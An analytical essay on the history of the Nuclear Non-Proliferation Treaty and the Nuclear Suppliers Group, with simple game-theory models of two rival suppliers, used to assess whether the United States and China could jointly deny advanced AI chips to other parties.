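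Washington was meanwhile stationing nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe. It kept formal custody of the warheads, but congressional inspectors who toured the bases in 1960 found that American control had become dangerously weak in places. The historian Leopoldo Nuti recounts this in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a set of reviews of new work on nuclear history. He argues that until the early 1960s, Washington cared more about a strong alliance than about limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

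### The shared NATO force

A dispute over West Germany held up the treaty for years. The Kennedy administration proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet of ships carrying nuclear missiles, with crews from several NATO countries. It wanted to give the West Germans a part in nuclear decisions so that they would not seek their own bomb. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified American papers, the Soviet Union and almost all European states opposed the force because it might give Germany too large a nuclear role.

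Moscow called the force a disguised form of proliferation. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, April 12, between Rusk and Dobrynin* (1963), the Soviet ambassador told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that the United States was itself starting to spread nuclear weapons. He said that even if Germany stayed out, the mixed units would give weapons to Italy, which had none.

West Germany bargained for the Multilateral Force. In July 1965 its ambassador read Rusk a statement from the West German foreign minister, according to a record published by the National Security Archive. The minister said West Germany could renounce nuclear weapons of its own if NATO settled its nuclear arrangements through the force or something like it. He also linked the question to German reunification, but Rusk rejected that link. Washington therefore had to choose between the force and a treaty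 with Moscow.

Moscow had trouble with its allies too. In October 1963 the Polish leader Gomulka asked Khrushchev for a meeting of Eastern European party leaders to decide on what terms the socialist countries might sign a nonproliferation treaty (*Letter from Gomulka to Khrushchev, Marked 'Final Version'*, 1963). He thought Khrushchev should be mending relations with China, and a treaty with the Americans looked like a move against Beijing.

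Gomulka had some reason to worry. That July, Kennedy had told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's bomb programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest, even though the Soviet Union's quarrel with China was already bitter. Kennedy was proposing the most forceful kind of joint denial, and its target was the country that today's proposals on AI compute treat as a partner.

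China's test the following year made American officials fear that India and Japan would follow. But the Johnson administration could not move on a treaty until it gave up the shared force, which was becoming a non-issue by August 1965, according to the National Security Archive's account. Washington proposed a draft treaty that month and Moscow proposed its own in September, but the drafts still differed over what alliances would be allowed to do.

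### Two records of one conversation

According to *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (Timerbaev, 1999), a history by Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who took part in the talks, the deadlock began to break in the summer of 1966. American and Soviet negotiators in Geneva tried out wording on each other "on a personal basis", which committed neither government. William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, then told Rusk that no treaty was possible unless it also covered transfers to groups of states.

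The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, arrived in New York that September with instructions to settle quickly, because delay would make a treaty much harder to get. His ministry had listed ten countries that might soon start making nuclear weapons. Six were American allies: Canada, Japan, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and, "especially dangerously", West Germany. The others were Sweden, Czechoslovakia (a Soviet ally), and India and Israel, the only two of the ten that went on to build the bomb.

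In the American record of the 22 September meeting, the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1966), Rusk told Gromyko that five nuclear powers were too many, and Gromyko answered that even one was. Rusk said that the danger came from other countries and hardly from the two powers themselves. Some countries were already "seven months pregnant", and others were demanding disarmament or security guarantees in return for signing. Foster warned that these demands were growing by the day. Rusk admitted that the two powers could not force anyone to sign, but thought they could influence other countries much more effectively once they agreed with each other.

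Gromyko kept asking whether Washington would agree in writing to keep nuclear weapons from its allies, both individually and as a group. Rusk called much of the argument over terms "theology" and said Moscow could not have a veto inside NATO.

In the Soviet version, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966), Rusk asked that his remark stay off the record, then told Gromyko that NATO and the United States had reasons of their own never to let West Germany use nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union wanted. The remark does not appear in the American version. Gromyko's staff had an interest in reporting good news to Moscow, but the remark fits what Rusk openly told Gromyko two days later, that the British, French, Belgians, Dutch and Greeks also had grave memories of the war.

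Both powers therefore wanted West Germany not to have nuclear weapons, but it was difficult to put this in a treaty without humiliating an American ally. An early draft explicitly banned transfers through military alliances, and President Johnson rejected it because he would not risk breaking NATO. By December 1966 the negotiators had a version that forbade the nuclear powers to transfer the weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever". This ruled out the shared force without mentioning it. Glenn Seaborg, who headed the American Atomic Energy Commission, said the wording did the job "without poking the Germans on the nose". A new government in Bonn, with Willy Brandt as foreign minister, made agreement easier by telling the American ambassador that Germany did not want nuclear weapons.

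The treaty allowed Washington to keep stationing warheads in Europe under its own control and to consult its allies about nuclear plans. The Americans gave Moscow these interpretations in writing in April 1967. The Soviets objected to just one, that a future united Europe might inherit British or French weapons, and said only that this interpretation did not bind them. Timerbaev explains that Moscow did not object to stationing because it wanted the same freedom in the Warsaw Pact.

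### The fight over inspectors

The other long argument was about who would inspect Western Europe. The members of Euratom, the European nuclear agency, already had its inspections and did not want the IAEA's as well. All of them belonged to NATO, so Moscow suspected that they would not really inspect themselves. On 24 August 1967 the two powers submitted identical drafts in Geneva, with the article on safeguards still blank.

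Washington offered a compromise that November, under which countries could make their arrangements with the IAEA individually or as a group. In December, the Soviet diplomat Yuli Vorontsov told the Americans that they had only a month or two left, because the non-nuclear countries were ganging up on both superpowers. The Politburo had to decide whether to accept the compromise, and Moscow did so in January 1968.

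Other governments then made limited changes to the text. Mexico had been the first to suggest a separate article on disarmament. The Americans had wanted no time limit, but Italy and West Germany wanted one, so the treaty was given an original term of 25 years. Australia's prime minister, John Gorton, objected to giving up the nuclear option for that long. American officials who visited Canberra found atomic energy staff confident that they could make a weapon at very short notice.

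The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968, with 95 votes in favour, and on 1 July the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and more than 50 other countries signed it. Seven weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia. The invasion delayed the American Senate's approval until March 1969, but the treaty still came into force in 1970.

### Weighing the motives

Soviet motives are easier to explain than American ones. Timerbaev names two main objectives, stopping the NATO force and keeping nuclear weapons from West Germany. Nuti quotes a document, found by the historian Balazs Szalontai, in which a Soviet diplomat at the UN said the treaty was "directed against the FRG". The diplomat said that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, whereas a West German one would risk a third world war. Soviet behaviour was consistent with this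 view. Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear test, which took place after West Germany had signed the treaty.

By 1968, American officials thought Moscow had begun with a "parochial concern" about West Germany but had come to value the treaty more widely, probably because of China's tests and the 1967 war in the Middle East, according to a State Department cable in the National Security Archive collection. The cable is a guess about Soviet thinking by officials who were pleased with their conclusion, but it may still be right, since the ministry's 1966 list went well beyond West Germany.

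The American change of course needs more explaining, because Washington had been promoting the shared force. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two political scientists, offer a theory they call superpower collusion. They argue that most countries would rather go without the bomb if few others have it, so they join the treaty willingly. A few want the bomb regardless, and someone has to stop them. Each superpower needed the other's help to stop them, both to share the burden and to ensure that its rival did not exploit its restraint by arming clients.

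Coe and Vaynman think Washington and Moscow could have had a treaty in the 1950s but saw advantages in letting selected clients have the bomb. Both governments changed their minds after finding nuclear-armed allies hard to manage. France tested a bomb in 1960 and withdrew its forces from NATO's command in 1966, while China became Moscow's open enemy.

Nuti disputes that France and China caused the change. He argues that Moscow's main worry had always been Germany, while Washington's was that the Soviet Union could now hit American cities. When the United States was nearly invulnerable, it could accept the risk of sharing its nuclear weapons with allies, but after the Berlin and Cuban crises, anyone in Europe with access to such weapons might start a war that destroyed the United States too. On this account, nonproliferation was partly a by-product of the two powers' effort to make their rivalry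 less dangerous.

The Soviet papers give Nuti some support. The 1966 instructions that Timerbaev describes treat China as a drawback of the treaty, because Beijing was using the treaty as proof that Moscow colluded with the Americans. The Foreign Ministry judged the treaty worthwhile anyway. Moscow had already lost China as an ally, so China could not be the country it was trying to restrain.

Nuti calls the change "parity", which is too strong if it means equal numbers. In 1967 the United States had about 31,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 8,000. The change mattered because the United States could no longer ignore the smaller force. A rival does not have to catch up for cooperation to become attractive, which matters for a comparison with China, whose share of AI compute is a fraction of the American share.

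There is better evidence for Coe and Vaynman's claim about the fear of being exploited. On 22 September, Gromyko repeatedly asked, in effect, whether Washington would stop arming its own side. There is less evidence that the burden of enforcement mattered. Neither man discussed that day how they would punish a country that built a bomb anyway, and the treaty has no enforcement procedure. The theory may explain how the two countries behaved later better than it explains why they signed.

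Moscow wanted the treaty mainly to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. Washington could agree once sharing weapons with allies looked more dangerous than refusing them. Both were chiefly denying the bomb to countries that depended on one of them for protection, which is much easier than denying AI compute to terrorist groups, as some proposals intend. The United States could promise to defend West Germany with American weapons, but neither Washington nor Beijing could offer a terrorist group anything comparable.

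### Terrorists came later

The negotiators of the NPT chose the phrase "any recipient whatsoever" to rule out a proposed nuclear-armed NATO fleet. The phrase also covers terrorist groups, which gives some support to the claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the treaty was meant to stop terrorists, but nothing in the treaty requires a government to physically secure its nuclear material.

Measures against theft and smuggling came afterwards, in agreements that get much less attention:

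- The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material opened for signature in March 1980, three months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. The United States signed at once and the Soviet Union that May. The convention sets standards for guarding material in international transport and makes stealing it a crime. A later amendment extended it to material in storage and use at home.
- From 1993 to 2013 the United States bought reactor fuel made from 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium out of Russian warheads. This was on top of the Nunn–Lugar money for securing Soviet weapons.
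- In 2006 George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin launched the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, through which dozens of countries, China among them, ran exercises and shared methods. Its work stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

The broadest measure is Security Council Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously in April 2004, shortly after A. Q. Khan's smuggling network was exposed. It requires every UN member to refrain from helping non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to make it a crime for them to try, and to control the relevant materials through accounting, physical security, border checks and export rules. The United States and Russia both sponsored it, and China voted in favour after the sponsors dropped a reference to intercepting shipments.

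The resolution defines a non-state actor as anyone acting without a state's lawful authority, so Washington and Moscow never had to agree on a list of rogue groups. It also leaves implementation to each government on its own territory, which is close to what Hendrycks and his colleagues want for chips. That makes it a better precedent for their plan than the NPT.

The resolution's weaknesses would carry over too. The committee that oversees it collects reports from governments but cannot inspect or punish them, and many poorer countries have been slow to pass the laws. Several governments also complained in 2004 that fifteen Council members were legislating for everyone else, much as Pakistan now complains about AI. The resolution also provides no way to stop a government that wants the weapon for itself.

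The United States and China have worked together on nonproliferation. China had supplied Ghana and Nigeria with small research reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium. Neither Washington nor Beijing wanted this bomb-grade material stolen, so American and Chinese specialists helped convert the reactors to a safer fuel. The old fuel went back to China, from Ghana in 2017 and from Nigeria in 2018. The amounts were small, around a kilogram each, and the African governments were willing.

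### How much of 1963 to 1968 exists now

Bad relations do not by themselves prevent cooperation. The United States was bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet client, throughout the negotiations. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* notes that the superpowers reached many of their nuclear agreements during periods of intense distrust and even active conflict.

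AI seems to have no equivalent of West Germany, the country Moscow feared most and one that Washington privately agreed should not have the bomb. Beijing would probably worry most about Japan or Taiwan, but Washington relies on both for its chip supply and has no wish to hold them back. Washington would name Iran or North Korea, which Beijing protects. The only fear that people in both capitals have voiced is of criminals and terrorists, which points towards something like Resolution 1540 rather than an NPT.

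Moscow also got something it badly wanted when the Americans dropped their plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. On AI, Washington is now moving in the opposite direction, licensing advanced chips to the Emirates and offering its technology to partners such as India. China has replied with an organisation for sharing AI with developing countries. This fits rather well with Colgan and Miller's account of the 1950s, when each superpower competed for clients by trying to offer more technology than the other. If the comparison holds, the next step is more likely to be common conditions on the technology both sides share, much like those of the IAEA in 1957, and joint denial would come later, if at all.

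Neither the United States nor China has had an experience like the ones that Coe and Vaynman think turned the superpowers against sharing. No ally of either country has used advanced AI to defy its patron. That could still happen, but Washington and Moscow had more than a decade of experience with nuclear allies before they signed the treaty.

For now, the fear of being undercut gives the United States only a weak motive to cooperate with China. In the 1960s either superpower could have supplied a client with what it needed for a bomb. China is short of advanced chips, so Washington can withhold them from most countries without Chinese help. The theory of collusion implies that Washington will want Beijing's cooperation more as China becomes able to export good chips, but by then Beijing would have customers it could lose by cooperating. China can already undercut the United States in open-weight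 models, the part of the trade that Chinese scholars least want to discuss limiting.

Mutual vulnerability exists in nuclear weapons, but in AI it is an assumption of MAIM. Washington and Moscow learned how vulnerable they were from the Cuban missile crisis, when leaders on both sides thought war might be days away. American alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model helped put AI on the agenda in May 2026, but the alarm was about criminals, and no US–China crisis over AI has been nearly as serious as the Cuban missile crisis.

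Even when all these conditions hold, other countries can exploit the rivalry between two patrons. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland argue in *A subtle call to greatness* that the Cold War's division gave countries outside the treaty chances to evade superpower pressure, and that American nonproliferation policy became far stronger after the Soviet Union collapsed. The treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 and most measures against nuclear terrorism date from that later period, when the United States had no equal.

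## How much nuclear spread the cooperation prevented

Ten countries have built nuclear weapons since 1945, and South Africa later dismantled its own. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries. The gap between his warning and the outcome may overstate how much nuclear spread US–Soviet cooperation prevented, though admirers of that cooperation tend to credit it with the difference. Kennedy's number was a worried guess, and many countries may have gone without the bomb for largely unrelated reasons.

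Two theories give the cooperation much of the credit for limiting nuclear spread. Coe and Vaynman study how the superpowers treated countries that stayed out of the NPT or broke its rules. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), Gheorghe studies who sold nuclear technology and on what terms.

### Why collusion needs willing countries

Some scholars see the NPT as a bargain between countries with the bomb and countries without it. Others see it as a cartel that the nuclear powers imposed on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman think it had to be both. A bargain alone could not stop the few countries determined to get the bomb, and a cartel alone would have had to coerce nearly every country, which even two superpowers could not do. Washington and Moscow could therefore police those few only because most other countries complied willingly.

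In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier (2008) sorts countries by how much they would give up by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Mexico, Senegal and Morocco had little to give up and joined quickly. South Korea joined after Washington threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction there and promised to keep its troops in the country. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out because they would have needed more than anyone was willing to offer. A single treaty text let the superpowers sign up the easy cases with little effort and reserve their rewards and threats for the harder ones. However, Verdier treats the nuclear powers as one player and so does not explain why two enemies would cooperate.

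Coe and Vaynman argue that each superpower feared the other would exploit its restraint. They tested the theory on a data set of how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join the NPT or to comply with it. If Moscow had regularly supplied or shielded countries that Washington was pressing, or the reverse, that would have been evidence against the theory. They found that the reactions fit it, and concluded that the regime had substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. Nuti, who disputes their account of why the collusion began, accepts in Maddux and Macdonald's review forum that they offer abundant evidence that it happened.

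A record of what the superpowers did cannot show what other countries would have done without them. Kaplow (2015) points out that countries can nearly always choose whether to punish, and argues that governments look for signs that pressure will work before they apply it. If so, the superpowers pressed hardest where they were most likely to succeed, and their record overstates their influence. Nuti adds that both superpowers were strict with a country at one time and lax with it at another, which is hard to explain without the rest of Cold War politics.

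### A game with two suppliers

A small game shows why restraint by two rival suppliers can last or collapse. The payoffs are made up, and Coe and Vaynman's model is more elaborate.

Suppose two suppliers, West and East, can each sell a plutonium plant to a third country. The sale is worth 4 to the seller in money and influence. If both offer, they split the business and get 2 each. Any sale gives the buyer a bomb, which harms each supplier by 5. In a second version, the buyer is a friend of West's, and the sale is worth 8 to West.

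| What the suppliers do | Ordinary buyer (West, East) | West's friend (West, East) |
|---|---|---|
| Both deny | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only West sells | −1, −5 | 3, −5 |
| Only East sells | −5, −1 | −5, −1 |
| Both sell | −3, −3 | −1, −3 |

With an ordinary buyer, "both deny" is stable. If East denies, West gets 0 by denying and −1 by selling, and East faces the same choice. "Both sell" is also stable, because a supplier who expects the other to sell loses 3 by selling and getting half the business, but 5 by denying and getting none. The outcome depends on what each expects of the other, so a believable promise is valuable even between enemies. That would explain why Gromyko kept asking Rusk in 1966 whether Washington would arm its own allies.

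The arrangement breaks down when the buyer is friendly. Whatever East does, West now does better by selling. It gets 3 instead of 0 if East denies, and −1 instead of −5 if East sells. East can work this out, so it sells too. West ends up with −1 and East with −3, and both would have preferred that nobody sold.

Repetition can solve this problem. Suppose a similar friend appears every year, and East denies each one until it sees West sell, then sells every time. If West cheats, it gains 3 once and loses 1 in every later year. West therefore does at least as well by denying if it expects three or more further years of dealings and values them as much as the present one.

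Detection can also sustain cooperation when the two meet only once. If East learns of the sale early enough to make its own offer, West gets −1 instead of 3. If the chance of this is three in four, West breaks even on average. Above that, West is better off denying its friend. Without detection, even repeated dealings do not sustain cooperation, because East cannot respond to a sale it never sees.

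Neither remedy works when a friend is valuable enough. If the sale is worth more than 10 to West, West comes out ahead even when East sells too, so East has no threat left that would deter it. Nuti similarly reads the record as showing that both superpowers treated nonproliferation as a luxury for times when nothing more urgent was at stake, and so tolerated some friends' nuclear programmes.

### More sellers and easier terms

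The United States and the Soviet Union were never the only sellers in the nuclear market. Britain, Canada, France and others were exporting by the 1950s, and Gheorghe thinks competition among suppliers drove the spread of the bomb. A seller who insists on strict inspections loses the contract to one who does not. The number of possible bidding wars also grows quickly with the number of suppliers, since a buyer with ten can choose four to compete in 210 ways.

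Great powers can stop this by organising the sellers into a cartel with common rules, most importantly a ban on selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. Gheorghe argues that a single dominant power is best placed to run such a cartel because no rival can undermine it. Two superpowers can each police their own camp, but only if their rivalry is fairly mild. Control is weakest when there are several great powers, because they have more trouble agreeing and each is more likely to leave the work to others.

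To test this, she traced the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, and compared the market with the number of nuclear-armed states.

| Period | Great powers | New nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|
| **1945–74** | Two, in intense rivalry | Seven: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel and India |
| **1975–90** | Two, in milder rivalry | Two: South Africa and Pakistan |
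| **1991–2014** | One | Net zero: North Korea built the bomb and South Africa gave it up |

The counts fit the theory, but they are small and the periods differ in length. Seven new nuclear states in 30 years is about one every four years, and two in 16 years is one every eight. The seven include the United States and the Soviet Union, which their own cartel could not have stopped. Without them, the early rate falls to one every six years, and a single extra case in 1975–90 would have made the later rate higher.

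Gheorghe has better evidence than the totals. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell steeply after the United States, the Soviet Union and other exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975. In the late 1970s, twelve countries either had the means to build a bomb quickly or were seeking those means or the bomb itself. No country that began such an effort in the later Cold War got a weapon. She thinks that without the group, many of the twelve would have gained at least the means to build a bomb quickly. The group can therefore have stopped at most about twelve countries that were already trying, though it may also have discouraged others from starting.

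Her three case studies support different parts of the argument, and the one on India shows suppliers competing. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow while the Americans were arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials later told the Americans about the benefits Moscow could offer. India also chose a British reactor design over a French one because it was better and came with more control. Washington and Moscow both wanted the business partly because each feared the other would be too lax about weapons. India made its first plutonium in 1964, in a plant that drew on American designs.

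South Korea began looking for a route to the bomb when the Nixon administration started cutting back its military commitments abroad. It turned to France for a reprocessing plant and Canada for reactors. Washington persuaded France to withdraw in return for compensation, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors. Seoul began to back down in January 1976. But France, Canada and South Korea were all American allies or partners, and Moscow was not competing for the contract. The case is therefore good evidence that one superpower could close off supply within its own camp, but weak evidence of what the United States and the Soviet Union achieved together.

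Romania is closer to a test of cooperation because it was a Soviet ally that bought nuclear technology from the West. In 1967 the Soviet Union offered it a reactor on condition that the Soviets supplied the fuel and took it back after use, which would have kept plutonium out of Romanian hands. Romania could get easier terms elsewhere, so it later bought Canadian reactors. In 1978, after the cartel had formed, France still sold it "hot cells", shielded chambers for extracting plutonium, and Romanian scientists extracted some in 1985. The programme turned civilian after the 1989 revolution removed Nicolae Ceaușescu. Gheorghe credits a stronger cartel, which did make foreign supplies very hard to get, but a new government with other priorities explains the change at least as well.

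Her claim that a single dominant power does best has some support outside the market. As Craig and colleagues note, American diplomats secured the indefinite extension of the NPT in 1995, which the two superpowers together had been unable to get. Her claim that several great powers do worst can't be checked against the years from 1945 to 2014, because the world had either one or two throughout. It rests on reasoning and on smaller examples. Gibbons (2021), for instance, notes that the five recognised nuclear powers had been meeting regularly for 11 years to assess the treaty but had done little to repair its weaknesses.

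### Other reasons to go without the bomb

McNamara's 1963 list of likely nuclear powers and the Soviet Foreign Ministry's 1966 list allow a rough check on these theories. Together they include thirteen countries. China, India, Israel and South Africa built the bomb, and none of them could count on a superpower's nuclear protection when it did. Of the nine that did not build it, all except Sweden were allied to a superpower.

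Alliance guarantees therefore explain a good deal of the restraint, and most of them were in place well before Washington and Moscow began to cooperate. Verdier's comparison of Norway and Sweden supports this. Norway ruled out nuclear weapons once it was in NATO, while neutral Sweden kept a weapons programme until 1972. But a guarantee is not always enough, since Britain and France built bombs as NATO members. Sweden's restraint also owed something to the treaty. Its prime minister told the Americans in 1963 that the decision would depend on whether West Germany got the bomb, which the two superpowers then agreed to prevent.

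Sanctions may also work better than they appear to. Nicholas Miller, the political scientist who studied nuclear aid with Colgan, argues that countries vulnerable to American sanctions tend to give up on nuclear weapons before Washington imposes any, so the countries that do get sanctioned are mostly the stubborn ones. Gheorghe replies that sanctions fail if the target can still buy what it needs, as North Korea and Iran did from Pakistan. Both could be right, but most of the sanctions were American, so their success would again be little evidence that joint denial works.

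Technical difficulty is harder to weigh because the experts disagree. Jacques Hymans blames the slow progress of many later programmes on rulers who interfered with their own scientists. If he is right, some of those programmes would have failed without a cartel. R. Scott Kemp argues that a country can develop simple enrichment centrifuges largely by itself. If he is right, a cartel could not have stopped a competent programme. Either argument reduces the credit the superpowers deserve for limiting nuclear spread.

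The biggest gap in Gheorghe's account is that it doesn't consider **lack of demand**. She takes each country's wish for a bomb as given and asks only whether it could buy the means to build one. She counts Saudi Arabia as the only country still seeking the capability by 2014. The cartel may have made the others give up, or they may have stopped wanting the bomb as their wars and rivalries ended.

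### Did the treaty itself work?

*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. Supporters of the treaty say that inspections make cheating riskier and reassure neighbours, and that joining strengthens domestic opponents of the bomb.

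Sceptics reply that the countries readiest to sign the treaty were those with no interest in the bomb. Measuring the treaty's effect requires knowing what members would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Non-members are a poor comparison because there are so few of them and they stayed out mainly to keep the option of a weapon. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 statistical studies and finds mixed results. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, two researchers who compiled the list of studies, found in their own work that members were less likely to pursue the bomb after accounting for countries' existing interest in it. Their result depends on how well they could measure a government's nuclear ambitions from the outside.

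Separating the effect of the cooperation from that of the treaty is harder still, because the NPT, the suppliers' cartel and a thaw in the Cold War came within about seven years of each other and applied to almost every country at once. Cooperation most likely stopped a handful of countries from getting the bomb, far fewer than Kennedy feared would get it. Its main contribution was to prevent rival offers that would have weakened each superpower's hold over its clients. Much of the remaining restraint came from alliances and from countries that did not badly want the weapon.

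### What the theories predict for Washington and Beijing

In 2019 Gheorghe expected rivalry among the United States, China and Russia to weaken the nuclear suppliers' cartel and sharply increase the number of nuclear states. She saw early signs in China's nuclear sales to Pakistan and in a deadlock over admitting India or Pakistan to the cartel. Saudi Arabia was already playing suppliers against each other. No country has acquired nuclear weapons since, though seven years is a short time for a weapons programme.

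Diplomacy has gone more as she expected. The NPT's review conference in May 2026 ended without agreement, the third in a row to do so. War on the Rocks reports that the immediate cause was that the United States insisted on singling out Iran's noncompliance, and Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the nuclear powers' reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously. Such failures may make further ones more likely. Kaplow (2014) finds that where countries comply because they expect others to, a regime's past record affects whether they keep complying.

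Applied to AI chips, Gheorghe's theory weakens the case for joint denial. It predicts that control works best when one power dominates the market, and the chip market is now close to that. Once China can export good chips, there will be two suppliers in an intense rivalry. The closest match in her account is 1945–74, when seven countries got the bomb.

Coe and Vaynman's theory is more optimistic about cooperation between rivals, but it requires most governments to be willing to go along, and most want AI chips. It also assumes that both powers want to stop the spread. In 2017 Macdonald asked whether China would share the Soviet Union's desire to collude, and that is still unknown for AI.

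In the two-supplier game, how much an agreement prevents would depend on the buyer. If chips for an ordinary data centre in Brazil are worth 4 to the seller and do 1 of harm, both suppliers gain even when both sell, so neither has reason to want joint denial. If a sale to a terrorist group is worth 1 and does 5 of harm, neither would want to make the first sale. Agreement matters most between these cases, when the buyer is dangerous to one supplier and valuable to the other, as Iran might be. Repeated dealing would help less if either government expected superintelligence to settle the contest within a year or two, because there would be few later rounds in which to punish cheating.

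Gheorghe disagrees with Coe and Vaynman most about whether rivals can keep denying a technology to others while their own relations are bad. Détente collapsed after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, so how Moscow handled nuclear exports in the following years is some of the best evidence on this question.

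## Soviet conduct in the nuclear suppliers' groups

By the time Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, Moscow had agreed with its Western competitors on rules for nuclear exports through two overlapping groups of supplier countries. Neither group had its own treaty or any means of enforcement. Each government only promised to sell on the same terms as the others.

### Turning a treaty clause into a list

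Article III of the NPT, the model for Belfield's chip agreement, makes IAEA safeguards a condition for exporting nuclear material and equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process or produce it. The negotiators did not specify which equipment this covered, so one government might demand inspections for a pump that its competitor sold as ordinary equipment.

Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen countries met informally in Vienna, with the Swiss professor Claude Zangger in the chair. They wanted common terms for nuclear exports "on a basis of fair commercial competition", according to the Zangger Committee's *History*. In 1972 they agreed on two memoranda, which together became the trigger list. One covered materials such as uranium and plutonium, and the other covered reactors, reprocessing plants and other equipment. A country outside the treaty that buys anything on the list must promise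 not to use it for weapons, accept IAEA inspections, and demand the same of anyone it resells to.

None of this was legally binding. Each government told the others that it would apply the list through its own export laws. Most, including the Soviet Union, also said so in letters to the IAEA, which circulated them in September 1974.

France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the NPT and wanted no part in a committee tied to it. Other sellers had little reason to keep to the committee's list if France would supply the same goods without conditions. The list also left out the know-how needed to build the equipment it covered.

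### Seven governments in London

India's nuclear test in May 1974 persuaded Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, to try a different group. He had been dismissive of the NPT, but he did not want the United States policing exports alone "like Don Quixote", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). His staff proposed either a large public conference or a quiet meeting of the main suppliers, and he chose the meeting. The Nuclear Suppliers Group first met in London in April 1975, with the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan.

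Kissinger's advisers assumed that the Soviet Union should take part in the nuclear suppliers' talks. They thought it was not yet a major exporter but had followed nonproliferation norms in its dealings. Their only worry was that Moscow might dislike being the sole communist participant, so they planned to tell it that its allies could join later. Moscow had agreed to attend by December 1974, months before France, and East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia joined in 1976.

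France was harder to win over, and neither West Germany nor Japan was likely to join without it. French diplomats feared that France would look like part of a cartel of rich nuclear states. Kissinger assured them that the group would decide by consensus, that its decisions would not affect contracts already signed, and that its meetings would stay confidential. An American official accepted at the time that the result would be limited to what every member would agree to.

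The suppliers agreed their guidelines by the end of 1975 and kept them secret for two years. They published them through the IAEA in February 1978, partly because developing countries suspected something worse than the text contained. In the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978), fifteen governments declare that they want to "remove safeguards and non-proliferation assurances from the field of commercial competition". The main rules go further than the Zangger list:

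- Buyers must promise not to make any nuclear explosive, which closes the loophole of the "peaceful" explosion that India claimed to have carried out.
- Small quantities are exempt. A supplier can send one country up to 500 kilograms of natural uranium or 30 tonnes of reactor-grade graphite a year without conditions.
- Suppliers should "exercise restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. A country that buys an enrichment plant may not enrich above 20 percent without the seller's consent.
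- If the buyer opens another plant of the same type within 20 years, suppliers treat it as a copy and it needs safeguards too.
- If a buyer breaks its promises, the suppliers consult, and until they finish none of them may undermine what the others might decide to do.
- Any change to the guidelines needs everyone's consent.

The consultation rule addresses the fear that if one supplier cancels a sale, a rival will offer to make it instead. Breaking the rule carries no penalty, so it works only if each supplier expects to need the others' restraint later.

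### What Moscow argued for

The suppliers' longest dispute was over how much of a buyer's nuclear industry should be open to inspection. "Project" safeguards cover only the goods sold and whatever those goods produce, so a country can run an inspected foreign reactor beside an uninspected one of its own. Under "full-scope" safeguards, suppliers sell no listed goods until the buyer opens all its nuclear sites to the IAEA. France objected because this makes a country outside the NPT take on much of the treaty without signing it.

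Canada pushed hardest for full-scope safeguards in 1975. British officials believed that four of the seven suppliers were in favour and two more would follow if France did, according to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history of the group that draws on British government files. In 1976 Soviet delegates discussed full-scope safeguards with British officials, including the possibility of cutting off buyers that refused them. The Soviets doubted that some American proposals were practical, according to a summary in Nonproarchive's *Pages 4-5 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976* (2023), part of an online collection of British papers.

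By the spring of 1977 Britain and the Soviet Union had written a joint text. Nonproarchive's *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023) records that most delegations supported it but the French did not. Britain was drafting rules with the Soviet Union, the leader of the Warsaw Pact, while France, a fellow NATO member, blocked them.

The suppliers' group nearly broke up in September 1977. France wanted to end the meetings because it thought the group had done its job, and the State Department (1977) instructed the American embassy in Paris to argue against this. According to a second State Department (1977) telegram, sent after the meeting, Washington had expected the Soviets to "excoriate and isolate" the French and the West Germans for blocking progress. The Soviets were also threatening to leave the group as hopeless. By then the Americans, like the Soviets, wanted full-scope safeguards, but they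 put keeping the group together first. The suppliers agreed only to look at the question again, with no deadline, and nobody walked out.

Stewart lists West Germany among the countries that wanted further meetings. But the American telegram and a British record of 1978 both place it firmly with France, so it probably had little enthusiasm for meetings, at least those about full-scope safeguards.

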